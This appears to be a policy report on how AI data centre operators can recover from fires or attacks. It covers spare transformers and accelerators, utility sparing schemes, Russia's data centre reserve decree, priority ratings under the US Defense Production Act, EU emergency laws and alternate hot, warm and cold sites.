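The burned hall held 25 MW of computing hardware, which would cost $650 million at Epoch AI's price. If accelerators have a useful life of five years, a stored set loses about $130 million of its value in a year. Forgoing a 10% return on the purchase money costs another $65 million, and storage and insurance at 1% add $6.5 million. The total is about $200 million a year, more than 200 times the cost of holding the transformer.

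At the example site, this reserve would not speed up recovery, because newly ordered racks would arrive before the builders finished the hall. Stored accelerators help only if a hall with power and cooling is available.

A fire that ruins every rack with soot but leaves the building usable is a more favourable case for the reserve. The reserve would avoid the 6 to 12 month wait for new racks. A 25 MW hall earns about $16.5 million to $25 million a month. With the shorter wait and the lower income, the saving is about $100 million, so the reserve would lose money even if the operator needed it every year. The saving rises to $300 million with the longer wait and the higher income, and the reserve would then break even if the chance of needing it were 67% each year.

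The table shows how far the results move. Dollar figures are in millions.

| Spare | Assumptions | Yearly holding cost | Saving per use | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Quick recovery, lower income | 0.9 | 130 | 0.7% |
| Transformer | Slow recovery, higher income | 0.9 | 490 | 0.2% |
| Transformer | Quick recovery, rented generators after two months | 0.9 | 60 | 1.5% |
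| Transformer | Quick recovery, but a 50% chance that the strike also destroys the spare | 0.9 | 65 | 1.4% |
| Accelerators | Burned building | 200 | 0 | Never worthwhile |
| Accelerators | Usable hall, 6-month wait, lower income | 200 | 100 | Never worthwhile |
| Accelerators | Usable hall, 12-month wait, higher income | 200 | 300 | 67% |
| Accelerators | As above, but the hardware keeps its value | 70 | 300 | 23% |

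The useful life of the accelerators is the least certain of these assumptions. In the 12-month case, the break-even chance is about 55% if they last seven years and 96% if they last three. The shortage could also slow the fall in their value, since a rack that nobody can buy new may sell for nearly as much a year later. But even if the price did not fall, the operator would have to expect to lose a hall about every four years for the reserve to break even.

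The result is less surprising given that a stored rack gives up a day's work every day but saves work only during an outage, and few operators expect to be in an outage all year. At the lower estimate of income, 25 MW of racks in use would earn about $200 million a year, roughly what they cost to hold.

Spares are easier to justify for small parts. Suppose a liquid-cooling unit costs $300,000, serves 1 MW of racks and takes nine months to replace. If holding a spare costs 15% of its price each year, that is $45,000. Losing the racks for nine months costs about $6 million, so the spare is worth holding even if the chance of needing it in a given year is only 1%. Cooling units also wear out and leak in normal use, so the operator might need the spare even without an attack.

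### What power companies have learned

US power companies have shared spare transformers since the 2000s, and they also keep their own. *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs*, from EEI, the association of investor-owned power companies, puts the total number of spares its industry's companies own individually in the hundreds. Some are "cold" spares, kept in storage. Others, like the example site's third transformer, are "hot" spares, which are connected and running but not strictly needed.

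Some of the utilities that GAO interviewed said they could not afford spare transformers, even when they ran transformers on which the whole grid depended. Others doubted that regulators would let them recover the cost from customers. GAO interviewed only ten utilities in detail and warns against generalising from them.

One option is to share spares. The industry set up the **Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP)** after the attacks of September 2001. Members commit to keeping a certain number of spares. They must sell them to any member that loses substations in a terrorist attack, but only if the attack leads the president to declare an emergency. These conditions are hard to meet, partly because it can take time to establish why an attack happened. In December 2022, attackers damaged two substations in North Carolina and cut off about 45,000 customers, and investigators had still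 not established a motive early the next year. A data centre operator could face the same delay after an anonymous drone strike. A second scheme, SpareConnect, helps companies find one another's spares but doesn't oblige anyone to sell.

Grid Assurance holds a shared stock of spare equipment for its subscribers. According to the trade publication Electrical Marketing, they can draw on it after events such as physical attacks, cyberattacks, solar storms, earthquakes and severe weather, which is much broader than STEP's condition. But both schemes are for companies that own transmission grids, and most of their spare transformers are larger than 75 MVA. A data centre operator would probably have to form a similar pool with other operators, or arrange for its utility to own the transformers.

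In 2015 Congress also told the Department of Energy to plan a government reserve of transformers. The department's 2017 report to Congress, *Strategic Transformer Reserve*, instead recommended relying on voluntary industry action and existing reliability standards. Grid Assurance (2017) praised the decision, but it sells access to spares and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. In 2021 Congress asked for an assessment that would cover a stock of easily transported transformers. It was due in May 2022, but GAO found that the department had not done it by July 2023. GAO also found that the department had no plan for bringing smaller utilities into the sharing schemes, although the 2017 report had recommended doing so.

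The people GAO interviewed had practical objections to a federal stock of large transformers. Utilities order these to their own specifications, so the government would need many types. Somebody would have to decide who got one if several utilities lost transformers at the same time. Buying the stock would also make other buyers wait longer. That last objection is strong while the factories are full, but it would matter less if the government bought slowly or waited for demand to fall.

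Moving the transformers is difficult too. One utility told GAO that it had paid more than $400,000 to move a large transformer about 275 miles by road. The biggest ones need special railway wagons, and the US electricity industry had only ten of these in April 2023.

The Department of Homeland Security tried to solve this with RecX, a recovery transformer that crews could move and install quickly. The manufacturer ABB and the Electric Power Research Institute finished the prototype in 2011, and CenterPoint Energy tested it in its Texas grid in March 2012, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The design used three smaller single-phase units instead of one huge transformer. Lorries carried them from St Louis to Houston, and crews had them running in less than a week. The trial showed that transport and installation need not take months, but it was a planned exercise, with the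 route and the receiving substation ready. The department ended the programme with a final report and did not create a national stock.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, proposed a **virtual reserve** in September 2024. Utility Dive describes the government's role as a buyer of last resort, which would step in if US manufacturers' orders slowed. Manufacturers could then expand without fearing that demand would collapse before the new factories had paid for themselves. NEMA (2024), the manufacturers' trade association, supported the plan, which would reduce its members' risk at public expense. The plan might shorten lead times over several years, but it would not store any equipment, so it would not help a damaged site that needs replacements next month.

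By April 2026 the idea was still a proposal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed a version of it among the options open to Congress, in which the government would set a quota for distribution transformers, the small units that serve streets and buildings, and buy whatever the market did not. A separate industry effort on distribution transformers had reached a pilot with a few volunteer utilities, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). Neither would provide a data centre with a main transformer. FPRI came closer in November 2025, when it proposed a strategic reserve of key grid components, partly to protect data centres.

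It is uncertain how much grid equipment existing spares cover. In a May 2026 data request, PJM (2026) asked grid owners in its territory whether they had a spare strategy for equipment that takes a year or more to replace, and asked them to name each transformer without one. PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

### Forms of reserve

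An operator does not have to choose between a full warehouse and nothing. The table compares six ways of keeping replacements available.

| Form | What the operator gives up | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed stock | Interest, storage and lost value | Faults and old designs go unnoticed | Transformers, switchgear, pumps |
| Rotating stock | A delay before each delivery starts work | Shrinks if purchases stop | Servers, memory, network parts |
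| Retired machines | Resale value, storage and testing | Slow, and more likely to fail | Basic services |
| Pooled stock | Exclusive use | Several members may need it together | Transformers |
| Standard designs | Freedom to tailor each site | A design fault affects every site | Power and cooling equipment |
| Running machines with interruptible work | Progress on the interrupted work | Users may resist giving the machines up | Accelerators |

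With rotating stock, the operator installs the oldest items first and replaces them with new deliveries. If every rack waits three months, the operator always has three months' deliveries in reserve. This keeps the reserve up to date but does not make it much cheaper. Each rack spends a twentieth of its five-year life in storage, and four batches pass through each year, so the operator still loses a fifth of a batch's life annually, as it would if one batch sat unused. Rotation works best where the business needs some stock anyway. OVHcloud could release 2,000 servers on the day of the Strasbourg fire because it was constantly building and renting out new ones.

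Retired accelerators are cheaper to keep because they have already lost most of their value. Suppose a hall's worth of old racks would sell for $65 million and can do a quarter of the work of new ones. At the same percentage costs as the new set, they would cost about $20 million a year to hold and save up to $75 million in a 12-month wait. Keeping them breaks even if the chance of needing them in a given year is about 27%, compared with 67% for new racks. That is still high, and during a shortage the owner may do better by leaving the old machines in service.

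Pooling spare hardware helps most when members face separate risks. If ten identical sites share one spare transformer, the group breaks even if each site has at least a 0.07% chance of needing it each year. But one campaign can damage several sites in the same week, as it did at Yandex, and then most of them get no spare. The pool's contract should set the order of priority, and its members should not all be within range of the same attacker.

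Standard designs make it possible to pool spares. GAO's interviewees thought that standardising the existing grid would be very expensive and might require rebuilding parts of it, but a company about to build ten data centres can specify the same transformers, switchgear and cooling units for all of them at little extra cost. Local grids use different voltages, so one transformer may not suit every site, but manufacturers can make transformers that engineers can reconnect for different voltages.

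For accelerators, the best reserve is usually machines already running work that can be interrupted, such as experiments or non-urgent data processing. They earn money or produce research every day, so the holding cost is close to zero, and the operator knows that they function. Their normal work stops only in an emergency. The operator still needs to agree in advance whose jobs will stop, because every research team will think its own experiments should be exempt.

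### Keeping the stock usable

A transformer can be stored for years if staff keep moisture out and check the oil or gas inside it. Servers need clean, dry storage at a steady temperature, and their small batteries run down while in storage. Technicians should drain liquid-cooled racks or fill them with treated fluid, because leftover water can corrode the cold plates or freeze in an unheated warehouse.

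Stored hardware also falls behind on firmware, the software built into each device. After a year in storage, a rack may not work with switches that the operator has since updated, and it may have security flaws that newer firmware fixes. An operator could start up a sample every few months, install the updates and run a demanding job on it. The operator also needs to keep copies of the firmware, licences and passwords away from the site whose loss it is planning for.

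A small stock of sp are racks can be worth keeping because later models may not fit the hall. Suppliers replace their products quickly, and a newer rack may need different pipes or more power than a hall built two years earlier can supply. If a fire damages five racks in a large cluster, five identical spares may be far more useful than five better machines that the hall cannot accommodate. An operator could buy a few extra racks before the supplier stops making them. This is a much smaller commitment than keeping a whole hall in reserve, and the spares would also cover everyday failures.

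Spares should be stored where an attack on the data centre cannot also reach them. GAO says that a transformer stored on site needs the same fences, cameras and walls as the one in use, and one utility told GAO that bulletproof walls were too expensive to build across its system. Some utility officials suggested storing privately owned spares on secure federal property. For a data centre, a warehouse a few hours away by lorry may be enough, if the roads and bridges along the route can bear a transformer's weight.

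### Does anyone hold a reserve of AI chips?

No government or AI laboratory had publicly disclosed a reserve of AI chips for replacing damaged ones by early December 2026. Such a reserve could still exist, since a military or intelligence agency would have good reason to keep it secret. Large operators keep spare parts for everyday failures, and some may have racks in a warehouse because a new building is late. Those racks could serve as a reserve, but their owner bought them for other work and will want to install them as soon as it can.

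The cost of holding new accelerators probably explains why companies do not announce larger reserves. A government that depended on the machines for something like air defence might decide differently. If it valued a day of computing at ten times the market price, the break-even chance in the 12-month case would fall from 67% to about 7%. Even then, it might do better to use the machines for other work and interrupt that work in an emergency.

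### Russia's 10% reserve

Russia has imposed something similar by law. On 2 November 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring private data centre owners to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for state needs. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that the decree took effect immediately and gave owners ten days to comply.

Under the decree, owners can keep using their reserved capacity until a government subcommission calls for it, according to ServerNews. They then have 24 hours to hand it over, for a fee that the subcommission caps. The word "reserve" is misleading because the decree does not require anyone to buy spare machines or leave existing ones idle. In practice, the arrangement is the interruptible form of reserve, except that the state decides when to interrupt.

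The digital ministry wants the reserve capacity for services on its "white lists", about 900 sites and systems that it considers essential. It proposes that operators with no free capacity disconnect "non-priority clients" (Meduza, *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect 'non-priority clients'*, 2026). The disconnection would count as force majeure, so the operator would not owe those clients compensation. The state could put temporary managers in charge of an operator that failed to provide the reserve. The ministry calls the arrangement temporary but has set no end date.

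Most of the reserve will have to come from racks already in use. Experts cited by ServerNews on 24 November estimated that Russian data centres were close to 100% full, with about 80% of the country's rack space in and around Moscow. Two operators, DataHouse and Key Point, had written to ask clients which racks they would give up, warning that the operators would choose for any client who did not answer. DataHouse offered no discount for agreeing, but it would not charge for racks while they were unavailable. Other operators did not send letters, either because their contracts guarantee the capacity or because they read the decree as applying to themselves rather than to their clients.

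The 10% reserve is law, but it was not yet working in late November, when the ministry was still finishing the rules for using it. It also looks of limited use to a damaged AI site. Ten surviving sites would have to give up their full 10% to replace one site of the same size, and the state would decide whose work was important enough to qualify. Freeing a rented rack may provide only space and electricity, since the client often owns the servers in it. Ordinary racks also could not power or cool modern accelerators.

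The decree could still improve on what happened in October, when Yandex had to look for space with a minister's help in the middle of the crisis. It might also encourage a fairer arrangement, such as the interruptible tariff that ServerNews mentions, under which clients would accept the risk of losing their racks at any moment. If it cost less than the normal rent, clients whose work can wait could choose it, and the others could pay the full rent to keep their machines.

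The reserve would not protect data, however, because spare hardware in another city does not hold a copy of what burned. Maxim Gorshenin, an expert interviewed by Business FM, made this point about the 10% rule in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex's losses support his point, since the company says only customers without backups on its platform lost data (Открытые системы, *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных*, 2026). More computing capacity would have given those customers a place to restart but would not have recovered their files.

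## Can a contract or a law move a damaged operator up the supplier's queue?

A contract can move a damaged operator up the queue, but usually only if the operator signed it before the damage. In the US, the government can also order a manufacturer to serve one customer ahead of others, although it mostly uses this power for the military. Neither route shortens the 7 to 14 months that a factory probably needs to build a large transformer.

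### What a supplier can promise

A **reserved production slot** is factory time that a manufacturer sets aside for one buyer, usually for a deposit that the buyer loses if it doesn't order. Slots come up on fixed dates, so an operator whose site is struck has to wait for the next one. If the operator of the example site reserved one transformer slot a year, that wait would average six months, and the transformer would take 13 to 20 months in all. An ordinary order takes 12 to 30 months, so the slot helps only when the queue is long. If the deposit is 10% of a $6 million transformer, each unused slot costs $600,000. That is two-thirds of the yearly cost of keeping a spare, which could be running in about two months. Slots are more useful to a company that buys equipment all the time, because it can redirect its next delivery to the damaged site.

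With **prepayment**, the buyer pays early and the supplier commits part of its future output. Paying for the burned hall's $650 million of hardware six months early would cost about $32 million in lost returns, at 10% a year. The buyer will have planned its delivery schedule around its own growth, so the schedule has no spare units to replace hardware lost in a fire unless the contract adds a right to extra units. The buyer may also lose its prepayment if the supplier goes bankrupt.

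**Stock held by the supplier** can ship within days. The supplier's fee has to cover the same interest, storage and ageing that the operator would pay for with its own stock, so the arrangement is cheaper only if several customers share the stock. The first customer to need it may then use it all. The contract should state who owns the goods, because a US manufacturer may have to give equipment it is holding for an ordinary customer to one whose order has a government rating.

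An **option to buy** gives the operator the right to buy a set quantity of hardware, sometimes at a set price. Fixing the price will be expensive, since Hlushchenko estimates that graphics cards became three to five times more expensive in a year. An option that guarantees only delivery could cost much less. Suppose a manufacturer charges 5% of the hardware's value, or $32.5 million a year, for the right to the next 180 racks off the line. If the hall is usable and the option saves $100 million to $300 million, it breaks even when the yearly chance of needing it is between 11% and 33%. Stored racks needed a yearly chance of at least 67% to break even. The manufacturer can sell the option at this price because it keeps no racks idle and makes other customers wait instead.

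A **guaranteed delivery date** is only as strong as the penalty for missing it. Contracts for heavy equipment often charge the supplier around 0.5% of the price for each week of delay, up to a cap of perhaps 10%. On a $6 million transformer, the cap would be $600,000. The example site loses that much in about a day and a half when 18 MW of its machines are idle. A supplier offered a much higher price by another buyer may sell the transformer to them and pay the penalty.

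An **emergency repair crew on retainer** promises to arrive within a day or two. At the example site this would barely change the restart date, because the cleaned hall has to wait for power, but the crew could stop corrosion early. If prompt drying cut the share of ruined racks in the sooty hall from 30% to 5%, it would save about $160 million of hardware. A retainer of $200,000 a year would then be worth paying even if the operator expected such a fire only once in 800 years. But the restoration company may have sold the same promise to every data centre in the region. An operator can ask how many other customers hold the contract, and sign with another firm based elsewhere.

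Force majeure clauses can weaken any of these promises. An attack on the operator doesn't normally excuse a supplier whose own factory is untouched, but the same war might close a port, cut off the supplier's components or keep its engineers out of the country. A repair contract that excluded war zones would have been of little use in the Gulf in March. A buyer can negotiate a list of events that don't count as force majeure, the order in which the supplier will serve customers when it can't serve them all, and the return of any deposit.

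### How much output is already sold

Company reports suggest that suppliers have little unsold output for a buyer who needs replacements after a fire. In its quarterly report to the end of October 2025, NVIDIA disclosed about $50 billion of commitments to its own suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity. In December 2025, the memory maker Micron announced that it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI accelerators. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, had 62 gigawatts of orders and reserved slots at the end of September 2025, or about three years' output at the rate it was aiming for. Nearly half of those gigawatts were reservations rather than firm orders.

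Large buyers commit just as early. Oracle's report for the quarter to November 2025 listed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Demand has grown since then. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) takes its 80% figure from Hubbell, a large supplier of that equipment.

A damaged operator can sometimes get equipment that someone else has already bought. Buyers whose halls are late may be glad to give up their racks to somebody who can use them immediately. The supplier often knows whose building is behind schedule, so a damaged operator should ask. Otherwise, moving up the queue means taking equipment that another customer was expecting.

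### How a US priority-rated order works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US president to put some orders ahead of others. For most industrial goods, the president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which uses it through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) defines national defence broadly to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the restoration of critical infrastructure.

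Suppose the example site is in the US and its operator wants a rating for a transformer. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. **The operator places an ordinary order.** It doesn't have to wait for the rating, because it can add one later. The supplier must then give the order preference from the day it receives the change.
2. **It asks the government for a rating.** A company can't rate its own order without authority. It first needs a federal department to determine that the work promotes national defence. For critical infrastructure, the request usually goes to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), while the Defense and Energy Departments handle their own fields.
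3. **An authorised official, or the operator if it receives authority, adds the rating.** A DO rating puts the order ahead of all unrated ones. A DX rating, which the government keeps for its most urgent programmes, also puts it ahead of DO orders. A further code identifies the programme, such as N7 for critical infrastructure, but doesn't affect the ranking. The order must name a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" doesn't count as one.
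4. **The supplier replies.** It has 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, but in an emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours. It generally has to accept, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest one it can.
5. **The supplier reschedules its work.** It has to do this only as far as necessary to meet the delivery date, but that can mean diverting goods that are finished and ready for another customer. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first.
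6. **The rating passes down the supply chain.** The transformer maker must place rated orders for the parts it needs, and its suppliers must do the same.

The last step is especially useful for transformers, whose makers often have to wait for parts. If the order still stalls, the operator can ask for special priorities assistance. The Commerce Department can then issue a directive that outranks even a DX order.

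If an immediate rating removed the whole queue, the example site's transformer might arrive five months sooner in the quick recovery and 16 months sooner in the slow one. At the lower estimate of income, that would be worth about $60 million and $190 million respectively. Each month officials spend deciding could reduce the operator's gain by up to $12 million.

The rules also limit what a rating can do. A new DO order can't displace rated orders that the supplier has already accepted, and the military places a great many. Nobody may use a rating to get goods earlier or in larger quantities than needed, so an operator can't build up a reserve this way. Using a rating to buy raw copper, sand, gravel or crushed stone requires special permission from the Commerce Department, which could complicate a rebuild that needs thousands of tons of concrete.

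Suppliers can refuse some rated orders too. They may turn away a buyer who won't meet their normal payment terms, or a private buyer who makes the same product itself. They may also refuse to sell a product they make only for their own use if they have filled no orders for it in the past two years. A cloud company that makes accelerators solely for its own data centres could therefore probably refuse to sell them.

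### Would a data centre qualify?

The president can use the priority power only for a material that is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Transformers and accelerators are scarce, but it would be harder to show that a particular data centre needs them for national defence. An operator that runs computing for hospitals, emergency services or the armed forces has a reasonable case, and a much stronger one than an operator that trains a commercial chatbot.

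Federal agencies have rated grid equipment before, when they used priority ratings on contracts to restore Puerto Rico's electricity network after the 2017 hurricanes. That was a public emergency affecting more than three million people, and a company with one damaged building might struggle to argue that its case is comparable.

In 2026 the publicly announced uses of the Act for the grid have mostly involved funding rather than ratings. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) describes a plan to fund new transmission capacity in the two states. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to this money as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out. Such funding may eventually make the grid more resilient, but it doesn't move any operator's transformer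 order up the supplier's queue.

The Commerce Department's list of approved programmes has a category for critical infrastructure but none specifically for data centres. Some data centre equipment may still carry ratings, particularly under military contracts, but this is hard to check because the government rarely publishes individual rated orders.

A damaged American-owned site abroad could in principle qualify for priority. The definition of national defence covers help for other countries' critical infrastructure, and the regulation has a procedure for requesting that help through FEMA. Amazon or the government of Bahrain could in theory have used this procedure to get American equipment sooner, but would have had to persuade the US government that replacing cloud servers in Bahrain served US national defence.

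### The Act's expiry date

On 5 December 2026, most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire in six days. Congress has always passed the Act for limited periods, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years: from October 1990 to August 1991, including during the fighting in the Gulf War, and in October and November 2025.

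Since then Congress has extended it in short steps. The annual defence bill moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September (GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

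Another extension looks likely but isn't certain. On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing to combine a new stopgap funding bill with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Either bill could include an extension, since Congress has used both kinds for this purpose within the past year. A dispute in the talks over military operations against Iran could delay the whole package.

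A lapse would matter most to an operator that did not yet have its rating. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note on the 2025 lapse, explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to ordinary ones until Congress renewed the Act. Contracts that already had ratings kept them. An operator whose site burned during a lapse would have to wait for Congress to renew the Act before FEMA could give it a rating.

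A longer renewal might also make ratings harder to get. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service finds that the bill would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. An accidental fire at one data centre would fit none of these. A drone strike might qualify if the president declared a national emergency over it, and presidents declare national emergencies fairly often. The Senate had no matching bill by August.

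### Priority orders in the EU

The EU has two priority schemes, both designed for crises that affect much of its economy. The Chips Act of 2023 covers semiconductors. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, covers many goods but excludes semiconductors.

| | US Defense Production Act | EU Chips Act | EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
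| When it can be used | When the president finds a national defence need | After EU governments activate a chip crisis stage | After EU governments activate an emergency mode |
| Who sets the priority | Authorised agencies and companies | European Commission | European Commission |
| Goods | Most industrial goods | Chips and related products | Goods listed for the crisis, excluding chips |
| Suppliers | Companies in the US | Certain chip factories in the EU, and companies that accepted the duty in return for public support | Companies in the EU |
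| Can the supplier refuse? | On limited grounds | On limited grounds, such as lack of capacity | Yes, but a request it accepts comes before its other contracts |

Neither EU law would help the operator of a single burned data centre, because the damage would not create a Europe-wide crisis, though a campaign against many sites might. The Chips Act protects digital infrastructure as a critical sector, and the emergency act could cover transformers if governments put them on the list. Approval would probably take longer than an American rating, because governments have to agree that there is a crisis before the Commission can approach any supplier.

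The Chips Act also has little power over the most important component, the leading AI accelerators, because factories in the EU don't make them. Most come from TSMC in Taiwan. A European priority order might still help by securing the simpler chips that control pumps and power supplies, since a liquid-cooling unit won't run without them. The Commission has been working on a second Chips Act, which could change these powers.

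This limit was relevant in October 2025, when China blocked exports from a factory of the Dutch chip company Nexperia and European carmakers began to run short of basic parts. The EU did not activate the crisis stage, but even if it had, it could not have ordered a factory in China to ship the chips.

### What priority cannot do

A priority order can change who gets a factory's next transformer, but not how many the factory makes. The Center for American Progress' *Make It in America* (2026) argues that the US must close a gap in domestic manufacturing of the most critical grid components. Until it does, a factory that makes five suitable transformers a year will still take two years to fill ten rated orders.

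The US government may also be reducing the number of suppliers. In August 2026 President Trump declared an emergency and moved to block some foreign-made equipment from the grid (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Manufacturers asked for clearer rules, especially for software and digital products whose origin is hard to establish. POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) notes that the American grid relies heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese, and that the order's effect depends largely on how the Energy Department applies it. An operator that plans to shorten its wait by buying a transformer in Asia should first check whether it would be allowed to connect the transformer to the grid.

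An American rating doesn't bind a factory in another country. The Defense Department has arrangements with several governments to help each other obtain supplies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule added nine countries to the list, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan. These arrangements are meant for defence, so a commercial data centre would probably need strong support from Washington to benefit. A rating could still apply to accelerators made in Taiwan once an American company has them in stock, and the company might then have to divert finished racks from another customer.

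Priority also doesn't override export controls or sanctions. The US extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East in October 2023, including the UAE and Bahrain. A licence to export the original machines may not cover their replacements, so an operator in a country with such restrictions should settle this while its site is still intact. Otherwise it might have to wait for a new licence even after reaching the front of the supplier's queue.

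Yandex can't use the normal supplier queue because the US, the EU and their allies have restricted exports of advanced chips and servers to Russia since 2022. It therefore can't simply sign a priority contract with NVIDIA or ask an American agency for a rating. According to The Insider, market participants expected Yandex to buy through several channels and thought a large volume of servers would be almost impossible to obtain before the end of 2026.

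Reports don't identify those channels. Some could be ordinary purchases from countries that don't apply the sanctions. Russia has allowed imports without the manufacturer's consent since 2022, which removes a problem under Russian trademark law but doesn't lift export bans imposed elsewhere. When a company buys in several smaller lots, each intermediary takes a margin, the machines may not match, and the manufacturer may not honour the warranty. Other Russian cloud companies were expected to buy more servers in the same months, so Yandex had to compete with them for whatever reached the country.

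The Russian government could order domestic suppliers to serve Yandex first, much as it has claimed a share of private data centres' capacity. But Russian factories can't make a substitute for an advanced NVIDIA chip, so the order would help only with equipment that is already in Russia or that Russian companies can produce.

### Who waits instead?

Moving a damaged operator up the queue delays the customers it passes. Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 accelerator racks a week and has a six-month queue of 26,000. If 180 racks for a damaged hall go to the front of the queue instead of the back, they arrive six months sooner and each of the other 26,000 racks arrives about 30 hours later. The total delay across all racks is unchanged, but waiting another day is unlikely to hurt any one customer much.

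Transformers are harder to share out in this way. If the factory diverts a finished transformer, the original buyer might have to wait a year or more for another. That buyer could be a hospital replacing a failing unit, or a utility whose customers would be at risk of power cuts in the meantime.

Something similar happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, a treatment for an eye disease that can threaten sight. Rated orders for vaccines had displaced the drug at Catalent, which manufactured it for Horizon. Supplies did not resume until the following spring. Most people would probably still put the vaccines first, but the patients who went without treatment had no part in the decision.

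A customer whose order is delayed also has little chance of compensation from the supplier. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages claims when they delay ordinary orders to comply with a rating, and this protection is one of the few parts of the Act that don't expire. It is fair to the supplier, which had no choice, but the customer bears the loss.

The usual reply is that a first-come, first-served queue isn't fair either. It treats a transformer for a speculative new data centre the same as one for a city's water pumps, and favours companies that were rich or farsighted enough to order early. Some uses are more urgent than others, so a government that can identify the urgent ones should be able to reduce total harm even though it can't reduce total delay.

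Whether a damaged operator moves up the queue depends on who decides. Under a private contract, the supplier decides, and usually puts the customer who paid most for priority first. In the US, officials decide whether a project deserves a priority rating, but equally rated orders are filled by delivery date, regardless of how many people depend on the equipment. A displaced customer can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal if it refuses. In the EU, national governments declare a crisis and the Commission selects which orders get priority.

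Officials may also stretch the meaning of urgency. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used ever wider definitions of national defence to subsidise favoured industries under the Act. This criticism is mainly about subsidies, but it also applies to ratings. AI companies have close ties to governments and can present almost any large cluster as a strategic asset. A hospital trust waiting for a transformer is unlikely to have the same access to government.

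One way to limit this would be to judge the services that depend on a data centre rather than the building. The example site can restart half its machines within two to six weeks. If its operator also runs an emergency-call system, it can move that system to the clean halls and shut down something less important. Its claim to another customer's transformer is then fairly weak, because the extra power would mostly restore commercial work. A site that had lost all power and held the only copy of hospital records would have a much stronger claim.

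For commercial work, the operator could instead buy another customer's place in the queue, so that whoever waits has agreed to it and is paid. Getting a transformer five months sooner is worth about $60 million to the example site. The operator could offer $20 million to a developer whose own building is running late, and both would be better off. The supplier would have to agree, and the transformer would have to suit the site.

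## Where can the work run while a site is out?

A chatbot can move to another site within minutes if the machines there already hold the model and have spare capacity for its users. A large training run could restart within a day or so, but only where thousands of linked accelerators are free. Copying the files is rarely the obstacle, since a fast link can carry a full checkpoint of a very large model in under an hour. If no site has enough free machines, filling an empty hall with new racks takes most of a year.

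### Hot, warm and cold sites

Planners classify alternate sites by how much already works there when a disaster happens. Swanson and colleagues define a **cold site** as one with space, electricity, cooling and telecoms connections, but no computers. A **warm site** also has some of the hardware and software. A **hot site** has all the necessary equipment and the staff to run it. They call it a **mirrored site** if it also receives a continuous copy of the data, so that it can take over almost at once.

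Their guide ranks the costs from low to high and the setup times from long to short, but gives no figures. The table gives rough figures for 25 MW, the size of one hall at the example site. The setup times for ordinary servers are rules of thumb.

| Site | Already in place | Ordinary servers ready | AI hardware ready | Yearly cost for 25 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Everything | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | $200 million if idle; little if it does interruptible work |
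| Warm | Power, cooling, a fifth of the machines | Hours to days | A fifth within hours, the rest in 8–15 months | $75 million |
| Cold | Power and cooling | Weeks | 8–15 months | $45 million |

Idle machines cost $7.9 million per MW a year, the same figure used in the rebuilding bill. An empty building costs $12 million per MW to construct, and holding it is assumed to cost 15% of that each year in lost returns, wear and upkeep. The 8 to 15 months include a wait of 6 to 12 months for racks, then two or three months to install and test them.

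A cold site used to be a sensible way to save money, because a supplier could deliver standard servers within weeks. An AI operator with a cold site avoids the wait for a building but must still wait for racks. The site may be more useful for housing machines that survived the attack. At the example site, 18 MW of working accelerators would sit idle for at least 11 months while the operator waited for a transformer. An 18 MW cold site would cost about $32 million a year to hold. If moving the racks took two months, it would save nine months of income, or about $107 million. It would therefore pay for itself if the operator expected to need it about once every three years. A spare transformer solves the same problem and is worth holding even if the operator expects to need it only once in 145 years.

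### What makes an AI site ready?

An alternate hall needs enough power for each dense rack, coolant at the right temperature and flow rate, and, for training, a fast network between the racks. If the racks are already there, their chips have to suit the model. Software tuned for NVIDIA's GPUs may need weeks of changes before it runs well on Google's TPU accelerators.

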